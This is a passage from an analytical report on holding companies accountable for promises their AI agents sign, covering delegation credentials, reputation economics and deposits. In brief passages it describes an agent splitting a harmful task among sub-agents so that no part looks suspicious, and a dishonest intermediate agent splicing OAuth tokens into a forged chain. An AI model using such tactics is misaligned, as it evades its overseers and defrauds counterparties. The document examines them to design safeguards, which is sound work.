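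These doctrines apply directly to Fenn, because a company is a legal person. They fit Harrow's own software less well. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, a report on a 2026 industry conference, notes that delegation law developed with estate agents and other human representatives in mind. For ordinary sales, the result is often the same anyway. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed its terms. Cases where a program goes beyond its instructions are harder. Otsuka and colleagues compared five jurisdictions and found that none had a liability framework for autonomous agents.

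### Conflicts that nobody intended

If two of Harrow's sub-agents each had authority to sell Friday night, both sales commit Harrow, whatever anyone intended. The log can prove that Harrow owes the same night to two buyers, but not that anyone lied. Similarly, in law, a seller who fails to deliver generally breaks the contract, whatever the reason, while fraud requires a dishonest state of mind. English courts have refused to find dishonesty by combining one person's innocent statement with another person's knowledge.

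Accidents of this kind become likely as agents multiply. Suppose a company has a sub-agents, each closing sales at random at an average rate r, and that after one of them sells the night, the others take a time d to find out. The probability that at least one of them sells it again in the meantime is

1 − e^(−(a−1)rd).

With ten sub-agents that each close a sale every 100 minutes on average, a delay of five minutes gives a 36% chance of a double sale. A delay of one minute gives 9%, and five seconds gives less than 1%. The chance depends on the product of the number of sub-agents, their speed and the delay, so a company that doubles its agents' speed must roughly halve the delay to keep the risk the same.

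The usual solution is to require a sub-agent to reserve the night in a shared calendar before promising it. The calendar accepts only one claim at a time, so no other sub-agent can promise the night while the first negotiates, even though that negotiation may fail.

The usual rule for delegating authority doesn't prevent these accidents. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, requires that each agent in a chain pass on no more authority than it has, and that outsiders be able to check this. If Harrow's planning agent has authority to sell every night this week, it can give one sub-agent Thursday and Friday and another Friday and Saturday. Each sub-agent has less authority than the planning agent, which the rule allows, but both can sell Friday. To avoid a conflict, the sub-agents' shares must also not overlap.

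*Bounded Agents* (2026) identifies a related gap in current credentials: they don't limit which permitted actions an agent may combine, or take account of what it has already done. For example, a credential that allows an agent to read documents and send email doesn't stop it from emailing the documents to an outsider. According to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), *Bounded Agents* addresses this by keeping a history of each session, with budgets, and refusing forbidden combinations. For Harrow, a single history would have to cover all its sub-agents.

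Harrow could also have an employee approve each sale. Reece's requirements provide for this, with each approval applying to one exact action and working only once. But an employee who has to approve hundreds of sales a day may stop reading what they approve, a risk that an official at NIST, the US standards agency, calls consent exhaustion.

A company might also prefer not to prevent accidents. If Harrow gives its sub-agents no shared calendar, they will sell some nights twice, even though no sub-agent lies and no employee orders a double sale. Harrow can then keep the extra money whenever a buyer fails to notice or complain. Ramil and colleagues warn that swarms of cloned agents allow fraud with plausible deniability, and this neglect would be a simple version of such fraud.

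This is a good reason to attribute conflicts to the principal without asking about intent. Harrow can install a calendar and its buyers can't, so Harrow should be responsible for the accidents. Intent can still affect the penalty. If Harrow cancels the second sale within a minute and refunds the buyer, others have little reason to avoid Harrow. A tenth double sale with no refund is hard to excuse, even if each one was an accident. The log can show this difference if it records cancellations and refunds as well as promises.

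### How a credential records the principal

Most current designs build on OAuth, a protocol that lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing their password. For example, a photo site's customer can let a printing service fetch some of their pictures. An authorization server, usually run by the site or company that holds the account, issues the application a token, a credential that lists what the application may do. Tokens are often signed text with named fields.

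An extension called Token Exchange adds a field for the acting party, so that a token can name both the principal and the agent. For Harrow it would work like this:

1. Harrow approves a planning agent. The server issues a token with Harrow as the subject and the planning agent as the actor.
2. The planning agent creates a sales agent and asks the server for a new token, presenting its own token along with the sales agent's credential.
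3. The server issues a token that still has Harrow as its subject. The sales agent is now the actor, with the planning agent nested inside that field as the previous actor.
4. The sales agent signs a promise with its own key. The buyer checks the server's signature on the token, checks that the sales agent controls the key, and finds Harrow's name in the subject field.

A second sales agent would get a token with the same subject. The log could then file both promises under Harrow, and the double sale would be visible even though the keys differ. (The log would have to publish a record of the chain rather than the token itself, since anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it.)

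Chan and colleagues propose a similar link for a different purpose. An agent might divide a harmful task among sub-agents so that no part looks suspicious, and an agent ID could connect the sub-agents' activities to the agent that created them. The ID could also reveal that one agent had harmed several counterparties. The same link would let a buyer find a conflict between two sub-agents' promises.

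However, the nested field has weaknesses as evidence. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* that only the server writes the field. The planning agent signs nothing, so Harrow could later deny that its agent had delegated the sale. The field also lists the agents but not what each was allowed to do.

A dishonest agent in the middle of a delegation chain can even obtain a false record. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) describes an attack called chain splicing, which became public on an OAuth mailing list in February 2026. The agent submits two tokens from different delegations, and the server combines them into a properly signed token for a chain that never existed. In a commitment log, such a token could make Harrow appear to have made a promise it had nothing to do with.

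Both drafts propose signing each step separately. In Liu and colleagues' design, each hand-over gets its own record, which names the agent that delegates authority and the agent that receives it. The server signs every record and the delegating agent can sign it too, so neither can invent or deny a step on its own. In Sweeney's design, the server issues a signed receipt for each step.

Longer delegation chains need not add much overhead. *AIP* (2026) describes a token that grows by 340 to 380 bytes with each delegation, so five delegations would add less than two kilobytes. In the paper's own tests, checking a token for a single step took a fraction of a millisecond, and the system rejected all 600 attempted attacks.

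### Where the chain breaks

Ordinary tokens work only at the service they were issued for. A token that lets Harrow's agent into a cloud provider's system is no use to a buyer elsewhere, and Chan and colleagues note that it can't be used to link the agent's dealings with different counterparties. Nested actor fields don't remove this limit, because they help only readers who receive the token and trust the server that issued it.

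A sub-agent may also use credentials from outside any chain, such as a key it generated or an account it opened by itself, and nothing then connects its promises to Harrow. Sweeney notes that agents often exist too briefly to register in advance, and that no standard covers how a new agent should get its first identity. According to Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organizations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. If all of Harrow's sub-agents shared one signing key, the log would catch every double sale between them. But Harrow couldn't tell from the signatures which sub-agent was at fault, and anyone who stole the key could make promises for the whole company.

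The hardest break to repair is between organizations. When Harrow hires Fenn, and Fenn's agent hires a third company's agent to write to customers, the buyer receives a chain that starts at a server it has never dealt with. Reece separates two difficulties. The buyer needs the keys to check the signatures, and shared infrastructure can provide them. The buyer must also know that the keys belong to Harrow, and no technical channel can establish that without some initial act that ties the keys to the company.

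The chain should also keep the same principal throughout. Reece finds that Token Exchange gives outsiders no way to verify this, so a company in the middle could replace Harrow's name with another. Each company's records cover only part of the chain, and anyone investigating a double sale would have to combine them.

Delegation doesn't always follow a single path, either. Harrow might hire two firms that both use the same specialist agent. Liu and colleagues leave cases where several paths lead to one agent to later versions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA that handles them by letting the agent keep its access when one path is revoked, as long as another remains valid. This is sensible for controlling access, but an agent that serves both Harrow and Calder also needs to record which path each promise came through.

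Even a perfect delegation chain can prove only that an agent acts for Harrow, not that some other agent doesn't. A principal hiding a double sale will have its second agent omit the chain or start a new one from a fresh key. Buyers would have to refuse any promise without a chain, and would still need a way to verify the organization at each chain's root. Delegation chains solve the problem of honest companies that lose track of their agents, and they make dishonest companies easier to hold responsible if buyers insist on a root that is hard to replace.

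### Delegation standards in 2026

No finished standard yet provides such a chain across organizations. Most of the work takes place at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. A new charter for its OAuth group, *Web Authorization Protocol* (IETF, 2026), took effect in June and extends the group's work to agents that act for users across several organizations. A second group, which deals with the identities of running software, has adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) as a starting point. Sweeney counts several dozen other drafts by individuals on parts of the problem, including his own and those by Reece and by Liu and colleagues. An individual draft has no official standing and lapses after six months unless somebody renews it.

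Payment and technology companies are pursuing a parallel effort through the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce* reports that the alliance's new groups will build on proposals from Google and Mastercard for proving that an agent acts for an authenticated user and within set limits. This mainly concerns buyers' agents, because shops want to know that the customer authorized the purchase. A commitment log also has to show who stands behind the seller.

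NIST published ten principles for agent identity in October. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarizes them, every agent should have its own identity that people can trace to whoever launched it. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten.

According to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, a World Bank specialist rated national identity systems as strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, partial at establishing on whose behalf an agent acts, and weak at proving that somebody may represent a company. Systems to confirm that a particular action falls within an agent's authority have yet to be built. The gaps are therefore widest for promises like Harrow's, where the principal is a company and the buyer needs to know exactly what the company's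 agent may sell.

### Identities that change hands

A chain shows who the principal was when the agent signed, but the name at its root may later belong to someone else. In the ERC-8004 registry, for example, an agent's identity is a transferable token, so its owner can sell it along with the agent's record.

Economists have studied this kind of trade with company names. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, models a firm whose only asset is its name, which summarizes its past performance. If customers can't see a change of owner, there is always an active market in names, and no equilibrium exists in which only good firms buy good names. If customers believed that only good firms bought them, they would pay a premium to any firm with a good name, and bad firms would then want to buy one too. Tadelis (2001), in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, finds that the price of a name rises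 after a success and falls after a failure, which gives owners some reason to protect it, but that better firms still can't distinguish themselves by the names they buy.

An identity's clean record in the log may therefore have been earned by somebody who has since sold the identity. Publishing transfers helps less than one might expect. *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names* (Deb 2012) shows that names can keep their value even if customers see them change hands, because customers may go on trusting the name. In that model the trust can be justified, since competent firms can set themselves apart through the names they buy, but a registry can't count on that. Some sales may also go unrecorded, because an owner can hand over a private key, or sell the company that holds the token, without any transfer appearing on the blockchain.

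Selling an agent's identity also creates false conflicts. Suppose Harrow promises its only machine for Friday night, then sells the agent's identity to Calder, which promises its own only machine for the same night. The log now contains two conflicting promises under one identifier, although both companies can keep their word. Comparing the dates of the promises with the date of the transfer would show that they came from different owners. However, Harrow could then promise its machine, transfer the identity to a second account of its own, promise the same machine for the same night again, and use the transfer as an excuse.

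A rule that outstanding promises stay with the identifier could close this loophole. Whoever acquired the identifier would have to keep those promises or compensate the buyers, so Harrow would gain nothing by selling it to itself. An honest purchaser could read the promises in the log before agreeing a price. The purchaser would still bear the risk of any promise that Harrow had made but not yet entered, and would presumably pay less for that reason.

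## Discarding a name after being caught

Instead of selling its identity to get rid of the record, Harrow could stop using the key under which buyers caught it and generate another. The log would still contain proof of the double sale, but that proof would be tied to a key Harrow no longer uses.

Long before AI agents could do so, people discarded online names after being caught. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells a newspaper story about a woman who won sympathy in an internet support group by inventing an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When the group found her out, she joined one for survivors of sexual abuse. That group banished her too, and she joined another, where she claimed to be dying of AIDS. After a similar hoax in a group of about 400 parents of premature babies, members began checking that people were such parents, and the suspicion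 put some newcomers off.

Friedman, an economist, and Resnick, who studies online communities, asked how much cooperation is possible when anyone can discard a name with a bad reputation, and how this burdens people who have done nothing wrong.

### A market of strangers

Their model has M players, who meet in random pairs in every period. Each player in a pair either cooperates or defects, and receives the following points:

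| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A player gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each defection lowers the pair's combined score by one point, from 2 to 1 to 0, so the average payoff per period is 1 minus the share of players who defect.

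At the end of each period, a fraction α of the players leave and are replaced by the same number of newcomers. If α is 0.1, a player stays for ten periods on average. No player knows in advance when they will leave. A public record lists whom each name has met and what both sides did. Before each period, a player can keep their name or take a new one for free, and nobody else can tell a renamed player from a newcomer.

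For a commitment log, defecting would correspond to selling the same night twice. The model's record is better than any real log because it contains every act and no false entries. Friedman and Resnick look for equilibria, sets of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

### Punishing the offender, or everyone

If names are permanent, punishing only the offender is enough to deter cheating. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rules in the previous period, and defect against anyone who broke them. Breaking the rules gains a player one point now but loses two in the next period if the player is still there. If α is the chance that the player leaves before then, the expected loss is 2(1 − α). With α = 0.1, that is 1.8 points, which is more than the one point gained.

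When names are free, the offender takes a new one before others can punish it. Everyone cooperates with newcomers, so it can cheat again in every later period.

Collective punishment makes a new name useless to an offender. If everyone agrees to defect forever once anybody defects, nobody cooperates with anyone after the first defection, whatever name they use. In theory, this deters every player from defecting as long as α is no more than one half.

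However, a single mistake ends cooperation for good. A player might press the wrong key, or lose a connection and appear to have walked out on the other player. Friedman and Resnick therefore assume that each choice goes wrong with a small probability ε. Sooner or later somebody defects by accident, so the long-run average payoff is zero. A few malicious players who enjoy the disruption would have much the same effect.

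The players could forgive one another after a fixed number of periods, but in a large market the next mistake would come too soon for this to help. With 10,000 players and one mistake per thousand choices, each period has about ten mistakes, and the chance of having none is less than one in 20,000. Commitment logs would have the same problem, because honest companies whose sub-agents don't share a calendar will sometimes sell the same night twice. If buyers refused to trade with anyone after the first double sale, the market would soon collapse.

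### Newcomer dues

Treating newcomers badly does work. In the strategy Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", two veterans (established players) cooperate with each other, and so do two newcomers. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates but the veteran defects with probability q. A public random number determines whether veterans defect against newcomers in a given period. Nobody cooperates with a name that has broken these rules, so an offender's best option is to take a new name and be treated as a newcomer again.

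The dues have to be just high enough that a veteran gains nothing by cheating and starting over. Cheating gains one point immediately. With probability 1 − α the player is still there in the next period, but now as a newcomer. In a large population with few mistakes, about a fraction α of the players it might meet are also newcomers, so there are two cases:

- With probability 1 − α it meets a veteran. Another veteran would have cooperated with it and given it 1 point, but with probability q it now gets −1. The expected loss is 2q.
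- With probability α it meets a newcomer. As a veteran it could have collected dues, which are worth one extra point with probability q. The expected loss is q.

Together these come to 2q(1 − α) + qα = q(2 − α). Since the player is there to suffer this loss only with probability 1 − α, cheating doesn't pay if (1 − α)(2 − α)q is at least 1. The lowest dues that prevent it are therefore

q = 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)).

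The cost to the market follows from the number of defections. A fraction α(1 − α) of all players are veterans who have just met a newcomer, and each of them defects with probability q. As every defection wastes one point, the average payoff is

1 − α(1 − α)q = 1 − α/(2 − α).

| Share leaving per period (α) | Average stay | Chance that a veteran exploits a newcomer (q) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
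| 0.01 | 100 periods | 51% | 0.995 |
| 0.05 | 20 periods | 54% | 0.974 |
| 0.1 | 10 periods | 58% | 0.947 |
| 0.2 | 5 periods | 69% | 0.889 |

With α = 0.1, a newcomer can expect to lose about 1.05 points in its first period, slightly more than a period of full cooperation is worth. It later recovers about half of that from other newcomers. The net loss is a little over half a point per player for every value of α in the table, so the total loss to the market depends mostly on how often new people arrive.

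Dues take many forms outside the model. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay sellers ship to established buyers at once but wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear, and that new sellers have to accept lower prices. When people traded cards for the game *Magic* online, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first and hope the other would reciprocate.

### Why other rules do little better

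Charging newcomers dues only after a period in which somebody cheated would make almost no difference in a large market, because at least one player nearly always makes a mistake that triggers the dues. The restriction would be meant to exempt most genuine newcomers, since punishing people who have only just arrived seems wasteful.

Friedman and Resnick prove that the same is true of every possible rule. For any target even slightly above 1 − α/(2 − α), no equilibrium reaches it if mistakes are rare enough and the population is large enough that many still occur each period. Their proof covers values of α below 0.3.

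Part of the proof considers a rule that treats next period's newcomers worse if there was more cheating in this one. Such a rule deters a player only if that player's own defection would noticeably change how newcomers fare. With 10,000 players and a 1% error rate, there are about 100 accidental defections per period, typically varying by about ten either way, so one more makes hardly any difference. The rule could single out a few players as exceptions, but nearly everyone else must expect to do worse as a newcomer than as a veteran, or they would cheat and return under a new name.

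The other part shows that letting veterans exploit newcomers creates this gap with the smallest total loss. When a veteran defects against a newcomer, the newcomer loses two points and the veteran gains one, so the gap between them widens by three while their combined points fall by one. If two newcomers defect against each other, each loses a point and no veteran gains anything. For the same reason, Friedman and Resnick conclude that starting newcomers on low-stakes deals is less efficient than letting veterans profit from newcomers. But every meeting in their model has the same stakes, so the comparison leaves out one benefit of small first deals, that a cheat can't take much.

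The theorem depends on several assumptions that may not hold in a market for agents' promises. The most important is that the population is large relative to the error rate. Among twenty firms with reliable software, months might pass without a double sale, and collective punishment could then work. The theorem also assumes that nobody can tell a player who has changed names from a real newcomer. If exactly 100 newcomers joined in every period, a 101st new name would show that somebody had changed theirs, so in the model, players occasionally lose their names by accident, which keeps the number uncertain.

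Everybody in the model also gains the same amount by cheating. Friedman and Resnick point out that if the gains differ, dues that are right for the average player will keep out some honest people and fail to deter some cheaters. Real sellers may also know when they are about to leave the market, and then the prospect of new dues won't deter them from cheating. Real buyers can choose whom to deal with, so they can refuse newcomers instead of exploiting them.

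Finally, the players cannot rely on courts or deposits. The paper's remedies are to charge for names or to limit each person to one, which changes the assumption that names are free and replaceable.

### What exposure costs Harrow

Friedman and Resnick did not write about commitment logs, but similar reasoning puts an upper limit on how much a log can punish anyone by exposing them. Let V be the value to Harrow of its future business under its present name, V₀ the value of starting again under a new one, and F the price of the new name. After Harrow is caught, it can carry on under the old name for whatever that is still worth, or pay F and start again. It will choose the better of the two, so it ends up with at least V₀ − F. The most it can lose is therefore

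(V − V₀) + F.

Suppose V − V₀ is $5,000 and a new name costs $100. Harrow loses at most $5,100, while its double sales brought in an extra $20,000. Even if the log exposed Harrow every time, it would still gain at least $14,900. Faster publication and a wider blacklist wouldn't change this, because they affect only the value of the old name, which Harrow doesn't need to keep.

If buyers become so wary of new names that V − V₀ rises to $30,000, the most Harrow can lose rises to $30,100. That is enough to deter it if its old name has become worthless and its chance of being caught by the log is at least two in three. But an honest company entering the market also starts $30,000 behind its established rivals. If 100 such companies enter in a year, they bear $3 million in dues altogether. When the dues are discounts, that money goes to the buyers, but when buyers stay away, deals that would have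 benefited both sides never happen.

The dues also have a ceiling. An honest company won't pay F for a name unless V₀ is at least F, so the loss can't exceed V if honest newcomers are to keep entering. If Harrow's future business under its present name were worth only $15,000, no treatment of newcomers that still let them in could make the loss outweigh a gain of $20,000. The gain also grows with the number of buyers. If Harrow sold the night to ten buyers instead of three, it would collect $90,000 more than it was entitled to, while the value of its name would stay the same.

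*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment in which a dealer with a strong reputation sold matched lots of vintage postcards, some under his usual name and some under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay more under the established name, by 8.1% of the selling price. If new sellers of machine time faced the same discount, Harrow would lose $810 on each $10,000 night, and 25 discounted sales would cancel out its $20,000.

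In a smaller experiment, the same researchers found that one or two bad reviews made no difference to what buyers would pay a new seller. Perhaps buyers already trusted new sellers so little that a bad review didn't lower that trust further, but some buyers may not have looked at the reviews.

Dues also make it more expensive to use several names at once. Harrow needed three keys, all new to the market, to hide its three promises. If buyers would prepay only a seller that had already given up $30,000 in dues, the two spare keys would cost Harrow $60,000. That is a poor investment for a single night's fraud, though Harrow could reuse the keys until someone connected them.

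### Strangers in file-sharing networks

Early file-sharing networks had the same problem with strangers. Users could download files without offering any, and if others shut them out for this, they could return under a new name. In *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, Feldman and Chuang cite measurements of the Gnutella network, where about 70% of users shared nothing in 2000 and 85% in 2005.

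Some users contribute even without the threat of punishment. *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2004) models each user as having a private level of generosity and contributing if it exceeds the current burden of contributing. This burden is 1/x, where x is the share of users who contribute, so it rises as others drop out. If generosity is spread evenly between 0 and 5, about 72% of users can go on contributing indefinitely. If the upper end falls below 4, no positive level of contribution can last, because each departure raises the burden on the rest until nobody contributes.

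A network whose users are not generous enough has to penalize those who don't contribute, for example with slower service. Whitewashers can avoid a penalty attached to their old name by taking a new one. Feldman and Chuang explain that unless a central authority issues irreplaceable names, the network may have to penalize all newcomers, including honest ones.

*Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Feldman, Lai and colleagues, 2004) used simulations to look for a rule with smaller drawbacks. In the standard set-up, 100 players exchanged files for 1,000 rounds. Receiving a file earned players seven points and supplying one lost them one, so they averaged six points a round if everybody helped. At the start, a third of the players always helped and a third never did. The rest reciprocated, meaning they were more likely to help players who had supplied a lot relative to what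 they had consumed. Players could switch to whichever strategy seemed to score best. In the test of whitewashing, the players who never helped changed their names after every transaction.

When the reciprocating players helped all strangers, cooperation collapsed because whitewashing was the most profitable strategy. Refusing all strangers worked if everyone could see a shared history of who had helped whom. Without a shared history it failed, because two reciprocating players who met as strangers refused each other and then counted the refusals against each other. Even with a shared history, it failed if no players in the initial population helped unconditionally, presumably because nobody would help a stranger first.

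Under the researchers' preferred rule, "Stranger Adaptive", a player bases its generosity toward strangers on how strangers have behaved recently. If strangers have supplied two files and taken eight, the player helps the next one with probability 2/8, or 25%. If that stranger takes a file without supplying any, the probability falls to 2/9, and if it supplies one, the probability rises to 3/8. When there are few whitewashers, newcomers therefore face little penalty.

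With a shared history, this rule did as well as refusing all strangers, until about a tenth of the players left after each transaction. It did much better when players could rely only on their own experience.

This doesn't contradict Friedman and Resnick's theorem. The simulated players copy strategies that seem successful, whereas the theorem is about players who each choose their best response. And when turnover is low, few players are new at any time, so even harsh dues lower the average payoff only slightly. With one player in 10,000 leaving per period, the standard rate in the simulations, Friedman and Resnick's formula gives an average payoff of 0.99995.

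The adaptive rule is less suited to large, infrequent deals such as Harrow's, because it responds to how often strangers cheat but not to how much they take. Harrow could wait until a run of honest newcomers had made buyers trusting, then sell the same night three times. Buyers would then be less willing to trust the next newcomers, even honest ones.

### What people do when names are free

Laboratory experiments can test whether people impose enough dues. In *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems*, Wibral (2014) had 288 students play 20 rounds of a trading game in groups of 12. In each round, a buyer received 10 tokens and could send any number of them to a seller. The experimenter tripled whatever the buyer sent, and the seller decided how much to return. The buyer then rated the seller as good, neutral or bad, and later buyers could see the totals. New participants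 joined during the game, so an unknown seller might really be new.

Wibral compared three markets. In one, sellers kept their ratings throughout. In another, they could erase their ratings for free before any round and appear as "new". The third had no ratings.

| | Permanent ratings | Erasable ratings | No ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sent by buyers | 7.04 | 6.00 | 5.16 |
| Buyers' average return | 61% | 36% | 16% |

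Free name changes thus removed much of the benefit of ratings. The differences between the first two markets are only marginally significant in the simplest statistical test, because each had only eight groups. But Wibral found the same pattern in a second game with different rules, where buyers bought from 96% of new sellers when ratings were permanent and from 52% when sellers could erase them.

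Sellers quickly learned to erase their ratings, and did so in 28% of the rounds in which they could. Of the sellers with one more bad rating than good ones, 86% erased theirs. As a result, 90% of the sellers who appeared new had actually erased their ratings. Buyers made an average return of 40% from the genuine newcomers but lost 10% on the others.

Buyers did become more cautious. They sent new sellers 4.88 tokens on average, compared to 7.38 when the label was reliable. But they sent only 3.29 to a seller with one more bad rating than good, so such a seller could expect about 50% more by changing its name. In Friedman and Resnick's equilibrium, an offender also does better under a new name, but the dues imposed on newcomers cancel out what it gained by cheating. Wibral's buyers sent new sellers too much for that to happen. They lost money on new sellers on average, and would have earned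 more by sending them nothing.

Cheating was therefore more profitable than honest trading when sellers could erase their ratings. Sellers who collected more bad ratings than good earned 20.74 tokens per round, while those with more good ratings earned 18.39. With permanent ratings, the two groups' earnings did not differ significantly. Sellers as a whole earned about the same in both markets, so buyers bore the entire loss.

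In *Endogenous Reputation Formation*, Kamei (2015) let people hide their names instead of replacing them. Students in groups of four played a repeated prisoner's dilemma that had a 95% chance of continuing after each round. Before each round, players chose whether to show their identification number. If a player hid it, their partner knew only that the player belonged to the group, and the player's move in that round did not go on their record.

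When hiding was free, players hid in 39.5% of cases if only their partners could see their record and in 30% if the whole group could. Hidden players rarely cooperated. Overall cooperation was 32 percentage points lower in the first condition and 19 points lower in the second than in groups whose players could not hide.

Kamei then charged two points for hiding. Players hid only about 3% of the time, and cooperation returned to roughly its level in the groups that couldn't hide. This is surprising because defecting against a cooperative partner gained five points, so someone who paid to hide could still come out three points ahead in that round. Kamei suggests that partners may see paying to hide as stronger evidence of bad intentions, and so be less willing to cooperate. If so, a small charge might deter more cheating than its size implies, at least in a group of four where the same people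 keep meeting.

### Recording kept promises

How easily people can escape a bad record also depends on what the record contains. Yamagishi and Matsuda (2003), in *The Role of Reputation in Open and Closed Groups*, explain a distinction they credit to Kollock, an earlier writer on online trade. If a system records only offences, newcomers start with the best possible score, so anyone with a worse one has a reason to change names. Newcomers start with the worst possible score in a system that records only good conduct, so a cheat gains nothing by changing names, and a trader who has earned a better score wants to keep it.

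In their experiments with Japanese students, reputation made the market more honest whether or not traders could change their names. But traders made substantially more money from a good record when name changes were possible than when they weren't. This fits the theory of dues, in which traders stay honest only if a good name is worth more than a new one.

If a commitment log only exposes conflicts, a key that Harrow generated this morning has as clean a record as the key of a company that has kept every promise for ten years. To make old names valuable, the log would also have to record which promises sellers kept, for instance with a signed confirmation from each buyer. Buyers could then ask for a seller's history instead of only checking for conflicts.

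A seller can build up a good record honestly and then exploit it. Wibral found signs of this among sellers who changed names often: they returned a fair share at first, then little or nothing just before erasing their ratings. In the simulations by Feldman and colleagues, cooperation collapsed after one player with a good record began to exploit it and others copied the tactic. Giving more weight to recent behaviour prevented the collapse, but it would also shorten the time for which a company's good years count with buyers, making an old name less valuable.

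The seller can also invent its history. Harrow could use its spare keys to buy from itself and confirm that every promise was kept, much as owners in the blockchain registries reviewed their own agents from other wallets. Feldman and colleagues simulated players who each claimed that the others had helped them 100 times. Every strategy that accepted the shared history as true failed against these players.

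In their solution, each player counts only help it can trace back to itself. If Ana has received files from Ben, and Ben has received files from Carla, some of Carla's help counts with Ana. Cheats who vouch only for one another get no credit from Ana, however many favours they claim, because no such chain links them to her. The method kept cooperation going in larger groups than private experience alone could. A cheat could still get around it by vouching for the rest of the gang, but would first have to spend resources providing real service.

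A buyer using a commitment log could do the same calculation, counting a confirmation only if it came from a company the buyer had dealt with, or from one linked to such a company through other confirmed deals. Harrow's purchases from itself would then be worthless as evidence. But a first-time buyer would have no company to start from, and an honest newcomer with no connections would look the same as Harrow's spare keys.

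## Fees, deposits and credit limits

Even if buyers can't tell which keys belong to Harrow, they can make each key expensive to use. Fees, deposits and credit limits do this without revealing who the seller is. They also apply to new keys, which have no reputation to lose.

### One fee for rich and poor

Newcomer dues discourage people from changing names, and Friedman and Resnick consider charging an explicit fee for names instead. If offenders had to buy their new names, veterans would no longer need to mistreat newcomers. A slow registration process could have the same effect, but it would waste everyone's time, whereas a fee only transfers money.

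In their first version, the market divides each period's fees among the players who took part in the period before. Players who keep one name get back, on average, what they paid, while those who keep changing names subsidize the rest. But people who expect to leave soon wouldn't recover their fee, and others might stay only to collect payments. The operator could avoid this by keeping the money or giving it to charity, but then the fee would be a real cost to everyone who enters.

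A fee also matters less to a rich player than to a poor one. In Friedman and Resnick's example, players stay for ten periods on average, and a fee of F costs a poor player F points but a wealthy player only F/100. A player earns about ten points in an average stay if everyone cooperates, so a fee above 10 keeps poor players out. Cheating gains one point, and the cheat has a 90% chance of still being in the market and needing a new name. Deterring a wealthy player therefore requires 0.9 × F/100 to be at least 1, or a fee of at least 111, which is far more than poor players would accept. Friedman and Resnick conclude that the best single fee will often exclude some players and still fail to deter the richest.

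The same problem arises when sellers are equally rich but make deals of different sizes. Each extra key brings Harrow another $10,000. A $10,000 fee per key would cancel the gain from using a key once, but a student who rents out a laptop for $5 a night would never pay it. The log could charge more for larger deals, but that would be closer to a deposit on each promise than to a fee for each key.

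### Deposits lost by signing twice

In a footnote, Friedman and Resnick mention that the holder of a name could instead post a bond and forfeit it if a central authority finds that the holder has misbehaved. They see an advantage in entry fees because fees don't require a central authority, which many internet users distrust. For equivocation, however, cryptography can replace the authority.

Ruffing, Kate and Schröder showed how in *Liar, Liar, Coins on Fire!* (2015). Their "accountable assertions" work like signatures, but each one applies to a context, such as a particular machine on Friday night. Anyone who sees two different statements signed by the same key for the same context can calculate the private key. That key also controls a deposit of bitcoins, which stays locked until a set date so that the signer can't withdraw it first.

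A simplified version shows why two statements reveal the key. Let x be the private key and c a secret number that the signer fixes for one context. To sign a statement, written as a number m, the signer publishes the number r for which

m + xr = c.

A reader who sees one statement has one equation with two unknowns. A second statement m′, signed with r′, has the same c, so the reader can eliminate it and find

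x = (m′ − m)/(r − r′).

For example, if x is 7 and c is 100, the signer publishes r = 10 for the statement 30 and r′ = 5 for the statement 65. Anyone can then divide the difference between the statements, 35, by the difference between r and r′, 5, to get x = 7. The real scheme uses very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that lets recipients check r without learning x or c.

The penalty is quick because nobody has to decide whether the signer was lying, but two sub-agents that share a key and sell the same night by accident would also lose the deposit. The key is exposed only if the contexts match exactly, so Harrow could keep it secret by describing the machine differently to each buyer.

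Harrow can escape the penalty by signing each of its three promises with a different key. No key has then signed two statements, so Harrow gets all three deposits back. Larger deposits would make little difference. If each key needed a deposit of $50,000 for a month, and Harrow could otherwise earn 5% a year on the money, the three deposits would cost it about $625, while the double sales bring in $20,000. Such large deposits would mainly exclude sellers who can't raise the money.

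### Deposits lost on non-delivery

A deposit can instead compensate the buyer whenever the seller fails to deliver. This works even when nobody can link the seller's keys, because each disappointed buyer claims against the deposit tied to the key used for that promise.

Suppose a buyer prepays X to a seller whose name has no value beyond this deal. If the seller keeps the money and disappears, it gains X but loses its deposit D and the fee F it paid for the name. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

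F + D ≥ X.

With a fee of $100, Harrow would have to deposit $9,900 for each buyer. If it sold the same night three times, it would lose at least two deposits, worth $19,800, and would have spent $200 on the two extra names. Together these cancel out the $20,000 gain. If buyers' claims succeeded only 80% of the time, the deposit would have to be $12,375 per buyer.

Each dollar can back only one promise at a time. If Harrow could show the same $9,900 to all three buyers, it would have promised both its machine and its deposit three times. Deposits are easier to track than machines or working hours, because the ledger that holds the money can record which promise each sum backs and block a second pledge.

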